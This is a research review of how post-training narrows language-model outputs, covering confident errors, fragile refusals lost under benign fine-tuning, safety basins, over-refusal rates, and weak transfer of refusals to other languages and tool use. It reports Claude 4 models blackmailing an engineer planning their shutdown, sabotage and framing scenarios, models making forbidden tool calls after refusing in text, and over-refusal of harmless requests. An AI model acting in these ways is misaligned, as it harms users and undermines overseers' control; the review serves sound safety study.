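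Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that preference data are biased towards familiar, typical text because people tend to prefer it. To test this, they used a dataset in which annotators had rated answers for both correctness and helpfulness, and took 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness ratings. Annotators gave higher helpfulness ratings to the answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability.

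If the reward includes a bonus of α · log π₀(y) for typical text, the best policy becomes

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^γ · exp( r_true(y) / β ), where γ = 1 + α/β

Here r_true is the answer's real quality. Even when two answers are equally good, training now raises the base model's odds between them to the power γ. With α at 0.5 and β at 0.1, γ is 6, and a 60–40 preference becomes 92–8. This bias may be one source of the sharpening that makes a model switch between nearly tied answers when a question is reworded.

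The same arithmetic could turn a base model's uncertainty into a consistent guess. Suppose the model gives one birth year for the obscure botanist a 20% chance and eight other years 10% each. A labeller who cannot check the year has no reason, apart from typicality, to reward one over another. With γ at 6, the first year's probability rises to 89%, so the model would usually give the same unsupported year.

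The size of this effect in real models is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, but they used likelihood per token. The formula uses the probability of the whole answer, so these estimates cannot be plugged directly into it.

Much of the lost variety can be recovered. A chat model asked repeatedly for a joke about coffee may tell the same one each time. When Zhang and colleagues asked instead for five responses along with their probabilities, variety in creative writing rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, recovering about two-thirds of the base model's variety. GX-Chen and colleagues changed the training, raising the reward for good answers that are unlikely under the reference model by just enough to make them as probable as the common ones. They reported more variety with no loss of quality.

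### A model that jumps from one answer to the other

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) gives the clearest example of a switch. Jang, Kim and Lee told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, then asked it 200 times. It answered A every time. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B every time. When they asked for a random integer from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of the calls.

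Raising the temperature, a sampling setting that flattens the probabilities, could not fix this. In some tests, the log odds between the top two tokens exceeded 14, or more than a million to one. Bringing such odds back to 70–30 would take a temperature near 17, and OpenAI's maximum is 2. Yet the model could write out the requested probabilities almost perfectly when asked.

Jang and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned models by the share of probability each put in the wrong place, from 0 (a perfect match) to 1. The average error was higher in the instruction-tuned models, rising from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral 7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5 7B. Public descriptions of the Mistral model mention SFT but no RLHF, which supports the Conjecture reply on this point. In OLMo 2, the error grew at every stage, from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after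 SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. Further pretraining on code did not increase the error in Qwen2.5, so extra training alone does not explain the increase. None of these comparisons separates the effect of safety data from that of other fine-tuning data.

The pattern has exceptions. On the 70–30 task, the tuned Llama model was almost exactly right and did better than its base model. The collapse also came on gradually. When the researchers applied a quarter, a half and three-quarters of the weight change between a base model and its tuned version, the error rose with the size of the change.

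The response changes completely from A to B, but the 70–30 and 30–70 instructions are also quite different. A test of abruptness would change the target in small steps, for instance from 55–45 to 45–55, and measure how steeply the answers changed.

In a second experiment, which used smaller changes, Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o a description of a person and asked how that person would answer a survey question. For 57% of the combinations of person and question, it gave the same answer in all 50 calls. Its answers became noticeably more varied when the researchers changed the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the description in the prompt, while changes to spacing, punctuation and the opening words made almost no difference. So even when the model had given the same answer every time, reordering the options could change it. The researchers don't know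 why, and they did not run this experiment on base models, which might be just as sensitive. The experiment also measured changes in survey answers, which are not errors.

On questions with correct answers, however, Zhou and colleagues found that fine-tuned models were steadier than base models when the questions were reworded. This fits the formula if most questions are far from a tie, but it means that any sharper switches are too rare to outweigh the gain in steadiness.

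### Whether narrow outputs cause failures or only accompany them

Low variety in a model's answers does harm when the repeated answer is wrong, but a model that always gives the same correct answer does not fail.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied errors of this kind, counting a wrong answer as self-consistent if 15 further samples all meant the same thing. As Qwen and Llama models got larger, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Checking whether samples agree worked well for detecting the errors that varied (AUROC 0.88 for Llama 3.1 8B on science questions) but failed for the self-consistent ones (0.46). A different model can help detect these, since Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent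 errors.

All of those models were instruction-tuned, so the study cannot say whether tuning produced the errors. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared five base models with their tuned versions on 22,267 factual questions. They counted wrong answers to which the model gave an average token probability of at least 95%:

| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, tuned | Confident answers that were right, base | Confident answers that were right, tuned |
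|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97 | 1,366 | 96% | 75% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50 | 1,768 | 97% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 97% | 89% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 | 560 | 97% | 89% |
| Qwen3 14B | 104 | 2,061 | 96% | 77% |

The researchers sampled ten more answers to each question that a tuned model had answered with a confident error. In 68% of cases, the model gave the same invented name all ten times. Based on the counts, confident errors made up 5% to 16% of the tuned models' wrong answers, compared with 1% or less for the base models. Chat formatting accounts for part of the increase, but when both versions of Mistral 7B received the same bare prompt, the tuned model still made 864 confident errors and the base model 63.

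Huang and colleagues' attempted remedy is the best evidence here that concentration itself causes some of the damage. DPO keeps widening the gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers. The researchers limited that gap, and in experiments with Mistral 7B this cut confident errors by up to 35% compared with ordinary DPO, without lowering performance on general reasoning tests. The two versions differed in this limit, so the comparison is evidence about the effect of the training objective. It doesn't show that the model switches less suddenly, because the researchers measured confidence, not how quickly answers change.

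Other evidence suggests that consistency and error can occur together without one causing the other. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) reports that models which apply medical concepts more consistently across related prompts are also more prone to a set of known medical mistakes, even after controlling for their medical knowledge. Within a single model, however, mistakes were not more common on the concepts it applied most consistently. If consistency caused the errors, the pattern would probably appear within models too, so some other difference between the models may explain both.

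Post-training also changes some of the answers a model ranks as most likely, as well as the spread of its answers. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) used models to predict the choices of about 208,000 people in psychology experiments. Post-trained models nearly always predicted these choices less well than their base models did, and in the Qwen family the difference grew with newer generations. The post-trained models' top choices also matched people's choices less often. Sharpening the probabilities alone would have left the top choices unchanged, so training must have changed some of them. A measured loss of variety therefore cannot explain every difference between a base model and a chat model, including differences in how they fail.

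Few of these experiments vary how familiar the inputs are. Huang and colleagues come closest, sorting some of their questions by monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page. Base models tended to give low probabilities to their answers about obscure subjects, while tuned models were often nearly certain of invented answers. Confident errors peaked for subjects with between 10 and 10,000 monthly views. This range fits the idea that the danger is greatest when a model recognises a name but has not learned the fact, but it is far too wide to show whether the errors set in gradually or abruptly as subjects become more obscure.

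## Why refusals are uniform and easily lost

Refusals are among the least varied text a chat model writes. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) compared how the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B began their replies to 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 harmful instructions from one dataset. The most common five-word opening accounted for about 1% of the replies to ordinary instructions and over 20% of the replies to harmful ones. Half of Llama's replies to harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information".

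Users can recognize a stock apology as a refusal, so uniform wording is not a failure in itself. The concern is that the model may not have learned the response firmly. Zhang and colleagues call this kind of response an "outlier mode", meaning one that would have had a low probability before safety training and whose wording hardly depends on the request. They argue that a model learns such a response quickly and loses it just as easily.

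### How a model learns a fixed refusal

To test the first half of this claim, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on a mix of harmful and ordinary instructions. They paired the harmful ones with a fixed refusal, a fixed sentence that was fluent but unrelated, or a reply written for each request. The model learned both fixed sentences within about 100 training steps and then repeated them almost word for word, even for harmful instructions it had not seen in training. It reproduced the individually written replies less exactly, but no model could be expected to match the exact wording of a reply to a new request, so the useful comparison is between the two fixed sentences.

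They also measured the gradient, which shows how strongly an example pushes on the weights. They used the same starting model and the same four harmful prompts each time and changed only the target reply:

| Target reply | Loss | Size of gradient | Similarity to the fixed refusal's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | 6.74 | 58.6 | 1.00 |
| Arbitrary fixed sentence | 7.09 | 54.4 | 0.30 |
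| Fixed refusal with an explanation | 4.30 | 26.2 | 0.23 |
| Natural reply to the request | 1.23 | 7.3 | −0.05 |

A loss of 6.74 per token means that the model gave a typical refusal token a probability of about 0.1%, compared with about 29% for a typical token of the natural reply. The SFT loss produces the largest gradients for improbable tokens, so this gap in probability probably explains much of the difference in gradient size. The test covered only four prompts and the model's output layer. The natural replies also differed from the refusals in length and in how closely they addressed the request, and Zhang and colleagues say they cannot separate these influences.

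### Natural refusals last only somewhat longer

If improbable, repetitive targets cause the problem, more probable and varied ones should help. Zhang and colleagues propose Naturalness-Enhanced Safety Targets (NEST), in which an instruction-tuned model analyses why a request is harmful and writes a reply based on that analysis. For Llama 3 8B, these replies averaged 117 words, and only 0.2% opened with a conventional refusal phrase.

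They trained three base models on 9,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful ones, varying only the replies to the harmful ones. They then trained each model on 10,000 more ordinary instructions, with no safety examples, and tested it before and after this further training on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. The last column below is the rate of safe replies after the further training divided by the rate before it.

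| Base model and safety data | Refusals taught | Harmful replies before | Harmful replies after | Safe replies kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SORRY-Bench | Fixed | 24% | 87% | 18% |
| Mistral 7B, SORRY-Bench | Natural | 11% | 70% | 33% |
| Llama 3 8B, BeaverTails | Fixed | 42% | 80% | 35% |
| Llama 3 8B, BeaverTails | Natural | 35% | 61% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Do-Not-Answer | Fixed | 49% | 75% | 50% |
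| Qwen2.5 7B, Do-Not-Answer | Natural | 29% | 59% | 58% |

The wording of the refusals matters, because the models differed in nothing else. But changing the wording doesn't solve the problem, since all six models gave harmful replies to most of the requests in the end. For Qwen, the harmful rate rose slightly more with natural refusals (30 points) than with fixed ones (26 points), so the natural version ended with a lower harmful rate only because its rate was lower at the start. A third version of Qwen, trained on an instruction-tuned model's usual replies, kept 68% of its safe replies, more than the version trained on natural refusals.

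The benefit was smaller still with DPO. An instruction-tuned Mistral model gave almost no harmful replies after safety training with either standard or natural preference pairs. After further ordinary training, the rate of harmful replies rose to 75% for the version trained on standard pairs and 71% for the version trained on natural pairs.

Further training can weaken refusals even when it doesn't resemble conversation. When Zhang and colleagues continued training Llama 3 8B on 7,473 school mathematics problems, its refusal rate on AdvBench fell from 61% to 16% if its safety training had used fixed refusals, and from 68% to 34% if it had used natural ones. After safety training, the two models wrongly declined about the same share of harmless but sensitive requests (9.2% and 9.6%), so the better retention with natural refusals did not come from refusing everything.

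Models that stop refusing may still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones internally. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines 15 fine-tuned versions of each of eight models. Compliance with harmful requests rose by at least five percentage points in 8 to 12 of each model's versions, yet a linear formula could still be used to tell harmful requests from harmless ones based on the models' internal activity. This suggests that ordinary fine-tuning mainly weakens the link between recognising harm and refusing.

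### A change in the model or a change in the input

These experiments change the model's weights and keep the requests the same, so the loss of refusals does not show that a model fails abruptly on unfamiliar inputs. A model might easily lose its refusals through further training but, without that training, still refuse reliably when requests are worded strangely. The results matter most to developers who customise a released model, because they cannot assume that the customised version is as safe as the one its maker tested.

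Researchers have also examined how suddenly refusals disappear as the weights change. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, added random changes to the weights of four chat models and measured

f(α) = S( θ + α·d )

Here θ is the original weights, d is a random direction scaled to the size of the weights in each layer, α is how far the weights move, and S is the share of 80 harmful requests that the model fails to refuse. The models stayed about as safe as before near α = 0, a region Peng and colleagues call a "safety basin". Beyond some distance, safety collapsed in what looked like a single step, while scores on three MMLU subjects changed more gradually.

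One example shows that a model can lose safety while keeping ability, or the reverse. With α at −0.25, Llama 2 7B Chat solved a simple arithmetic problem but complied with a request for a tutorial on computer viruses. With α at 0.25, it refused the harmful request but failed to solve the arithmetic problem. At −0.5 and 0.5, it produced gibberish.

The count of failures to refuse relied on refusal phrases, so it could misclassify such gibberish as harmful help. But Peng and colleagues found the same shape when a separate model judged safety, and the text stayed fluent until α passed about 0.4 in either direction, so gibberish doesn't explain the whole drop. They tested only about 20 values of α between −0.5 and 0.5, too few to show how steep the drop is between neighbouring values.

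### Whether the basin's edge is really a cliff

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, repeated this kind of test with newer models. They found basins, where performance stays flat and then collapses, for mathematics and coding as well as safety, so the pattern is not unique to refusals. Larger models had larger basins, while the performance of a Qwen model with half a billion parameters declined smoothly.

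The basins appeared when Chen and colleagues scored each generated answer as right or wrong, but the curves were smooth when they measured the likelihood of the correct response. All-or-nothing scoring has the same effect on long puzzles. Chen and colleagues argue that scoring doesn't fully explain the basins, because models inside a basin often reworded their solutions and still reached the right answer.

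Random changes are also a poor guide to what fine-tuning does. Chen and colleagues searched for the most damaging direction and found that a very small step along it destroyed every ability they tested. The changes made by ordinary fine-tuning fell between this worst case and a random direction. *AsFT* (2025) likewise describes the safety basin as wide along the direction in which safety training moved the weights and narrow along harmful directions.

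*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) uses the basin picture to warn that fine-tuning can destroy safety suddenly, while other abilities usually fade gradually. Zhang and colleagues tested how safety declines during fine-tuning on 1,000 to 10,000 ordinary examples. Harmfulness rose slowly at first, fastest at intermediate amounts, and then levelled off, a pattern they describe as gradual erosion rather than a single step.

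Chen and colleagues offer an argument that connects changes in weights to changes in input. A model's first layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W. Changing the matrix to W + δ adds δx to the result. If W can produce every possible output, some change e to the input satisfies We = δx, so the rest of the network receives the same numbers as it would after the weight change. A damaging change to that layer therefore has an equivalent change in the input. But the equivalent differs from prompt to prompt and need not correspond to any real words. The argument shows that damaging inputs exist mathematically, but not what happens as ordinary requests become less familiar.

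### What an average can hide

Because each harmfulness score is an average over many requests, the gradual erosion could still hide sudden switches on individual ones.

Many methods for preserving safety limit the average rise in loss on a set of safe replies. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) argue in *Beyond Average Safety* that such a limit permits large increases on some prompts, as long as those prompts are rare enough. Suppose the limit is 0.1. The loss could stay the same for 95% of the prompts and rise by 2 for the other 5%, and the average rise would still be 0.1. On that 5%, the safe reply would have become about seven times less likely.

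This proves that an average can mislead, but not that it usually does. Entesari and Fazlyab propose limiting the share of prompts whose loss rises by more than a set amount. In their main tests, half of the fine-tuning data was harmful, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary customisation. Their method kept the overall rate of harmful replies close to its level before fine-tuning, but it was not consistently better than rival methods in the worst cases. For Qwen3.5 9B, the 90th percentile of estimated harm under their method was between 0.82 and 0.86 on the three tasks, compared with 0.76 to 0.78 under SafeLoRA, an existing method.

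### Refusing harmless requests

Refusal training can also fail in the other direction, through over-refusal, where a model declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. The standard example, which *Discern Truth from Falsehood* uses, is a question about how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. In an example from *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), a user wrote about being proud of their Jewish heritage, and Llama 3 8B declined on the grounds that its response might seem discriminatory.

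*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) measured over-refusal in six commercial models in August 2026. The figures below show the share of prompts labelled harmless that each model declined in its own words, on one older test (XSTest) and two harder ones.

| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% |
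| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% |

Over-refusal has almost disappeared on the older test, but it remains common on tests that use harmless prompts deliberately written or selected to look dangerous. Some of what users experience as refusal doesn't come from the model. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's separate filter stopped another 17.4% of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts, almost three times as many as the model itself declined. A study that counts both as refusals could therefore attribute the filter's behaviour to safety fine-tuning.

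Models may over-refuse more when requests are spoken. *AOR-Bench* (2026) reports that Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of spoken requests that only seem harmful, and MiMo-V2-Omni refused 45.4%. All the models it covers refused less, on average, when they also received a written description of the background.

A high refusal rate does not guarantee safety. Al Hasan and Biswas tested 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation between over-refusal and compliance with harmful prompts (r = −0.03). On OR-Bench, Airavata 7B refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones, while the corresponding rates for Qwen2.5 7B were 0.8% and 0.2%. Safety therefore does not require over-refusal, although the two can be hard to separate within a single model. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that strengthening internal signals associated with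 refusal made models refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often.

### How sharp the boundary is

No published study appears to measure directly how steeply refusal rises as requests become gradually more harmful. The usual measures answer a different question. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses two quantities from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

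c = −½ ( z(H) + z(F) )

H is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, F is the share of harmless requests that it refuses, and z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A high d′ means the model separates the two kinds of request well, and a low c means it refuses readily.

Jordan's figures show why the distinction is useful. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 98.4% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and 45.2% of the harmless ones in FalseReject, which gives a d′ of about 2.3 and a c of about −1.0. Gemini 3 Flash refused 82.2% and 15.2%, which gives a d′ of about 2.0 and a c of about 0.05. The models separate the two sets about equally well, but Claude Haiku 4.5 refuses much more readily. Neither measure shows whether a model switches to refusing suddenly or gradually on requests that fall between the two sets.

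*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) uses 300 requests sorted into five levels of harm. The refusal rate was 0.3% at level three ("borderline") and 57% at level four ("likely harmful"). Gondil reports that almost no request had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%, and concludes that models tend to either comply or refuse, with fairly sharp transitions between the two.

The second finding is weak evidence, because each request had only three wordings. With one response to each wording, a model can refuse none, a third, two-thirds or all of them, so no request can have a refusal rate between 40% and 60%. The number of requests with mixed results is more informative. The two Claude models in the study each refused 32 to 38 requests in some wordings and answered them in others. If all 50 requests at level four had a 57% chance of refusal in each wording, independently,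 about 37 would give mixed results. The data therefore fit a broad zone of uncertainty at least as well as a sharp boundary. The jump between levels three and four is real, but the levels are categories Gondil defined, and the distance between them has no fixed size.

Repeating the same request gives some evidence of steadier decisions. Jordan took harmless prompts that a model had refused once and sent each one to that model four more times. Depending on the model, 2% to 15% of the usable prompts produced both refusals and answers. But the two judges disagreed most often on borderline replies, and under the most permissive way of handling those disagreements, the range rose to 22% to 34%.

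The boundary may also depend on which feature of a request becomes more harmful. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) tested a version of Olmo 3 on requests whose harm lay in the user's intent. Across four levels of severity, the model refused 0%, 17%, 0% and 17% of them, showing neither a sharp jump nor a steady rise. Refusals in a model like this might increase steeply if the wording became more alarming but barely change if only the purpose became worse.

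These tests also do not include a version of each model without safety training, so they cannot show whether that training sharpened the boundary. The RLHF formula predicts that it does when the KL penalty is weak.

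## Whether safe behaviour carries over to new languages, tasks and settings

Developers mainly use English chat requests to train models to refuse. A model may receive a harmful request in another language, or have software tools that let it act on the request instead of writing about it. These inputs are unlike the safety examples, but the model may still handle them competently. Harm could then increase abruptly, because the model can help and has not learned to decline in that setting.

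To measure how much of the training carries over, researchers need a model with safety training and a similar one without it, tested on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The share of the effect that transfers is then

(u₀ − u₁ on unfamiliar inputs) / (u₀ − u₁ on familiar inputs)

where u₀ is the rate of unsafe responses without safety training and u₁ is the rate with it. Suppose safety training cuts the rate from 40% to 4% in English and from 40% to 22% in another language. The cuts are 36 and 18 points, so half of the effect transfers.

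This share shrinks gradually under partial transfer as inputs become less like the safety data, whereas under all-or-nothing transfer it stays near 100% up to some point and then drops to almost zero. Comparing English with one other language gives a single value, which fits either pattern. An average share of 50% might also mean either that the training halves the risk on every request or that it works fully on half of the requests and not at all on the rest.

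### From English to other languages

Few studies report the rate of harmful output without safety training. *LSR* (2026), a paper on West African languages, cites earlier work in which RLHF cut harmful output by about 45% in high-resource languages, which have plenty of training text, and by 20% in low-resource ones. If the starting rates were similar, a little under half of the effect transferred.

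More encouragingly, *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) reports that DPO on English preferences alone made models less toxic in other languages. Transfer was stronger in languages that a model represented similarly to English, which the researchers could estimate from how well the model matched sentences to their translations. They did not test low-resource languages, where transfer is most in doubt.

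Findings on whether refusal carries over to new languages vary by model. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) covers 12 European languages and concludes that English safety training does not carry over reliably, although a 70-billion-parameter Llama model stayed safe where smaller models did less well. In *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026), after safety training in high-resource languages only, Gemma 2 9B complied with 1.16% of harmful requests on one multilingual test. Qwen3 8B complied with 5.88% on the same test and 23.39% on another.

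Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, compared 200 harmful requests in English with versions in 59 other languages. These are the shares that five of their models answered unsafely:

| Model | English originals | Average over translations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0% | 5.3% |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5% | 13.0% |
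| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0% | 13.7% |

Olmo appeared perfectly safe in English but gave some unsafe answers in other languages, so an English-only test would have missed the problem. It still avoided unsafe answers to about 86% of the translated requests. Unsafe answers were more common than in English in nearly every language tested. Llama, by contrast, was least safe in English. The translated versions also replaced some details of the requests, so language was not the only thing that changed.

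A model can also seem safer in a language because it is less able to give useful help in it. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) cite an analysis that attributes part of a similar reversal to weaker models' limited ability. In their own tests on national security and public safety, models generally gave less harmful content in Korean than in English. They suggest that some models treat Korean as a sign of risk. When they reduced the prompts to direct requests, closed models still gave slightly less harmful content in Korean, but open models gave more.

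Neuwinger and colleagues' training experiment gives clearer evidence that safe behaviour carries over to new languages. They fine-tuned several models on refusals and harmless answers in many languages. The average rate of unsafe answers on their multilingual test fell from 15.9% to 1.7% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 21.5% to 4.3% for Olmo 3 7B. The gains were similar in languages that were in the training data and languages that were not. However, Olmo also began to refuse many more harmless requests.

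### A gradual signal and a sudden refusal

Researchers disagree about what fails inside a model when a refusal does not carry over. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports that models can still separate harmful from harmless requests internally in lower-resource languages, but that this signal may not trigger a refusal. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) places the failure earlier, based on correlational evidence that requests in those languages are only weakly connected to the patterns that represent harm in English.

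The strength of a model's internal refusal signal may depend on the language. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) compares English with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. Models complied with harmful requests more often in Belarusian than in English, but the Belarusian signal still worked much like the English one. The signals extracted from Bashkir and Tajik were too weak or noisy to affect refusals reliably in any of the languages.

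When the internal signal that triggers refusal weakens, a model can switch abruptly from refusing a request to answering it, even though its average refusal rate over many requests falls gradually. Suppose a model refuses when an internal harm score is above 0.5, and a change of language lowers every score by 0.2. The model still refuses a request that scored 0.9 in English, but it now answers one that scored 0.6. If the scores kept falling, requests would switch at different points because they started with different scores.

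### From chat to tools

A model with tools can issue tool calls, structured commands that other software carries out, for example to make a wire transfer or retrieve a patient's record. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that refuse a request in chat also avoid acting on it. They wrote 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, each in a chat version and an ordinary version with tools. A program then checked the tool calls for forbidden actions, such as requesting protected data or skipping a required approval.

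The table divides the requests by whether the model refused the chat version. The last column follows from the published rates.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe tool call, if refused in chat | Unsafe tool call, if not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

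The third column would contain only zeros if refusals carried over fully, and the last two columns would match if the chat decision had no bearing on the tool decision. All five models fall between these two cases, though Qwen's chat and tool decisions are nearly unrelated. Command R's low rates are weak evidence of safety, because it called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It was also less likely to use tools in general, calling one on 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama.

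Across the five models, 73% to 100% of the tool calls made on harmful requests were unsafe. The models usually made no call or a forbidden one, and seldom found a safe way to use the tool. A chat model can give a vague or incomplete answer to a harmful question, but a model can't partly complete a wire transfer. If refusals weaken gradually, the resulting harm may therefore be more abrupt when the model can act than when it can only answer.

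Gupta and colleagues found some gradual weakening inside the models. In four of the five, the internal signal associated with refusal was weaker when tools were available, and in all five a weaker signal predicted an unsafe tool call (AUROC 0.76 to 0.86). Restoring the signal to its level in chat prevented 90% of Gemma's unsafe calls but only 13% to 34% of those made by the other models, so the weaker signal explains only part of the failure. Safety reminders in the system prompt also helped, though Qwen still made unsafe calls on 39% of the requests it had refused in chat.

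The tool versions named particular tools, so both the wording and what the model could do changed, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. It also did not include a model without safety training. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) found that newer models can also behave unsafely with tools. All six leading models it tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, sometimes declined a request in text while making the forbidden tool call.

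Long tasks may also weaken refusals. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) reports that models that handle images as well as text refused harmful requests less often when they used tools. The paper attributes this partly to the original request becoming less prominent as tool results accumulate. Repeating the request and image just before the final response restored some of the lost refusals, which suggests that the models did have relevant safety training to draw on.

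### Why chat training left a gap at Anthropic

Anthropic has described the same problem in its own models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models, in fictional scenarios, sometimes blackmailed an engineer who planned to shut them down. Nearly all of those models' safety training was chat without tools, but in the scenarios the model worked on its own with tools such as email.

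The researchers considered whether training had accidentally rewarded this behaviour. They concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety data, which left the model to fall back on what it had learned in pretraining. Misaligned behaviour was more common when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which supports this explanation because the new name may have weakened the link to the character taught in safety training.

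Another experiment fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different datasets and measured how often it took a harmful option in three scenarios involving blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Training on about 10,000 examples of a model behaving well in similar scenarios lowered the rate only from 22% to 15%. When the responses in the training examples also included reasoning about the ethics of the choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples brought it to about 1%.

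The most efficient training data was three million tokens of chat in which users asked for advice on their own ethical dilemmas. This data did not resemble the test, but it worked as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios built to resemble it. So chat training can carry over to tool use if it has the right content. The quality of the answers also mattered a lot. The rate was 19% when the researchers left out the step that rewrote the answers to fit Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave.

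Varying the format also helped. In another experiment, the researchers kept the users' harmful requests the same but added descriptions of unneeded tools and used longer, more varied system prompts. Safe behaviour in the test scenarios then improved faster during reinforcement learning. Lin and colleagues found something similar with puzzles, where varying the prompts prevented a collapse when the commands changed.

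These experiments isolate the effect of safety data better than a comparison between a base model and a chat model, because the versions of Sonnet 4 had the same starting point. They also show that a model can score well on one test and still misbehave in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included scenarios resembling the test, had a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data.

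### Teaching principles before fine-tuning

Developers cannot give a model examples of safe behaviour for every situation. Alignment midtraining is meant to cover the situations they miss by training a base model on documents about how an AI should behave, before it is trained on any demonstrations. *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tests how well this works with Dispatch, an invented task in which a model assigns trading runs to crews.

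Some models read documents about dispatchers who follow a charter, which shares work among qualified crews by fixed rules. Others read about dispatchers who maximise profit by choosing the cheapest crew. All then learned the task from 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. The test used cases where the motives disagreed. These are the results for GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, after 190 million tokens of midtraining:

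| Motive in the documents | Fine-tuning examples | Choices that fit the documents |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | All fit both motives | 90% |
| Charter | 2% favour profit | 13% |
| Profit | All fit both motives | 92% |
| Profit | 2% favour the charter | 46% |

When the fine-tuning data fit both motives, the models took their motive from the documents and applied it to cases they had not seen. Only 164 conflicting examples, 2% of the fine-tuning data, were enough to reverse the result. So few were probably enough because the other 8,028 examples fit both motives equally well, while all 164 favoured the same one. Real safety data may well contain a few such examples by mistake.

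This abrupt change was a response to the training data, not to an unfamiliar input. Baines and colleagues also varied the input by raising the price of the crew that the charter favoured. Models trained without conflicting examples kept following the charter as the price rose, while the model with 2% conflicting examples followed it less and less. This difference did not show in conversation, where both kinds of model described and endorsed the charter about equally often. The researchers compare this to an Anthropic experiment in which a model trained to seek reward took destructive actions but looked normal in chat tests.

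Rules that appeared only in the midtraining documents partly carried over to the models' choices. In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses. On the other two, GLM-4.5-Air made the right choice 53% of the time after charter midtraining and 19% after midtraining on unrelated text. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, the figures were 37% and 26%. Midtraining had much less influence when reinforcement learning without written reasoning replaced supervised fine-tuning. Most conditions had only one training run, and the task, assigning crews, is much simpler than deciding whether a request is dangerous.

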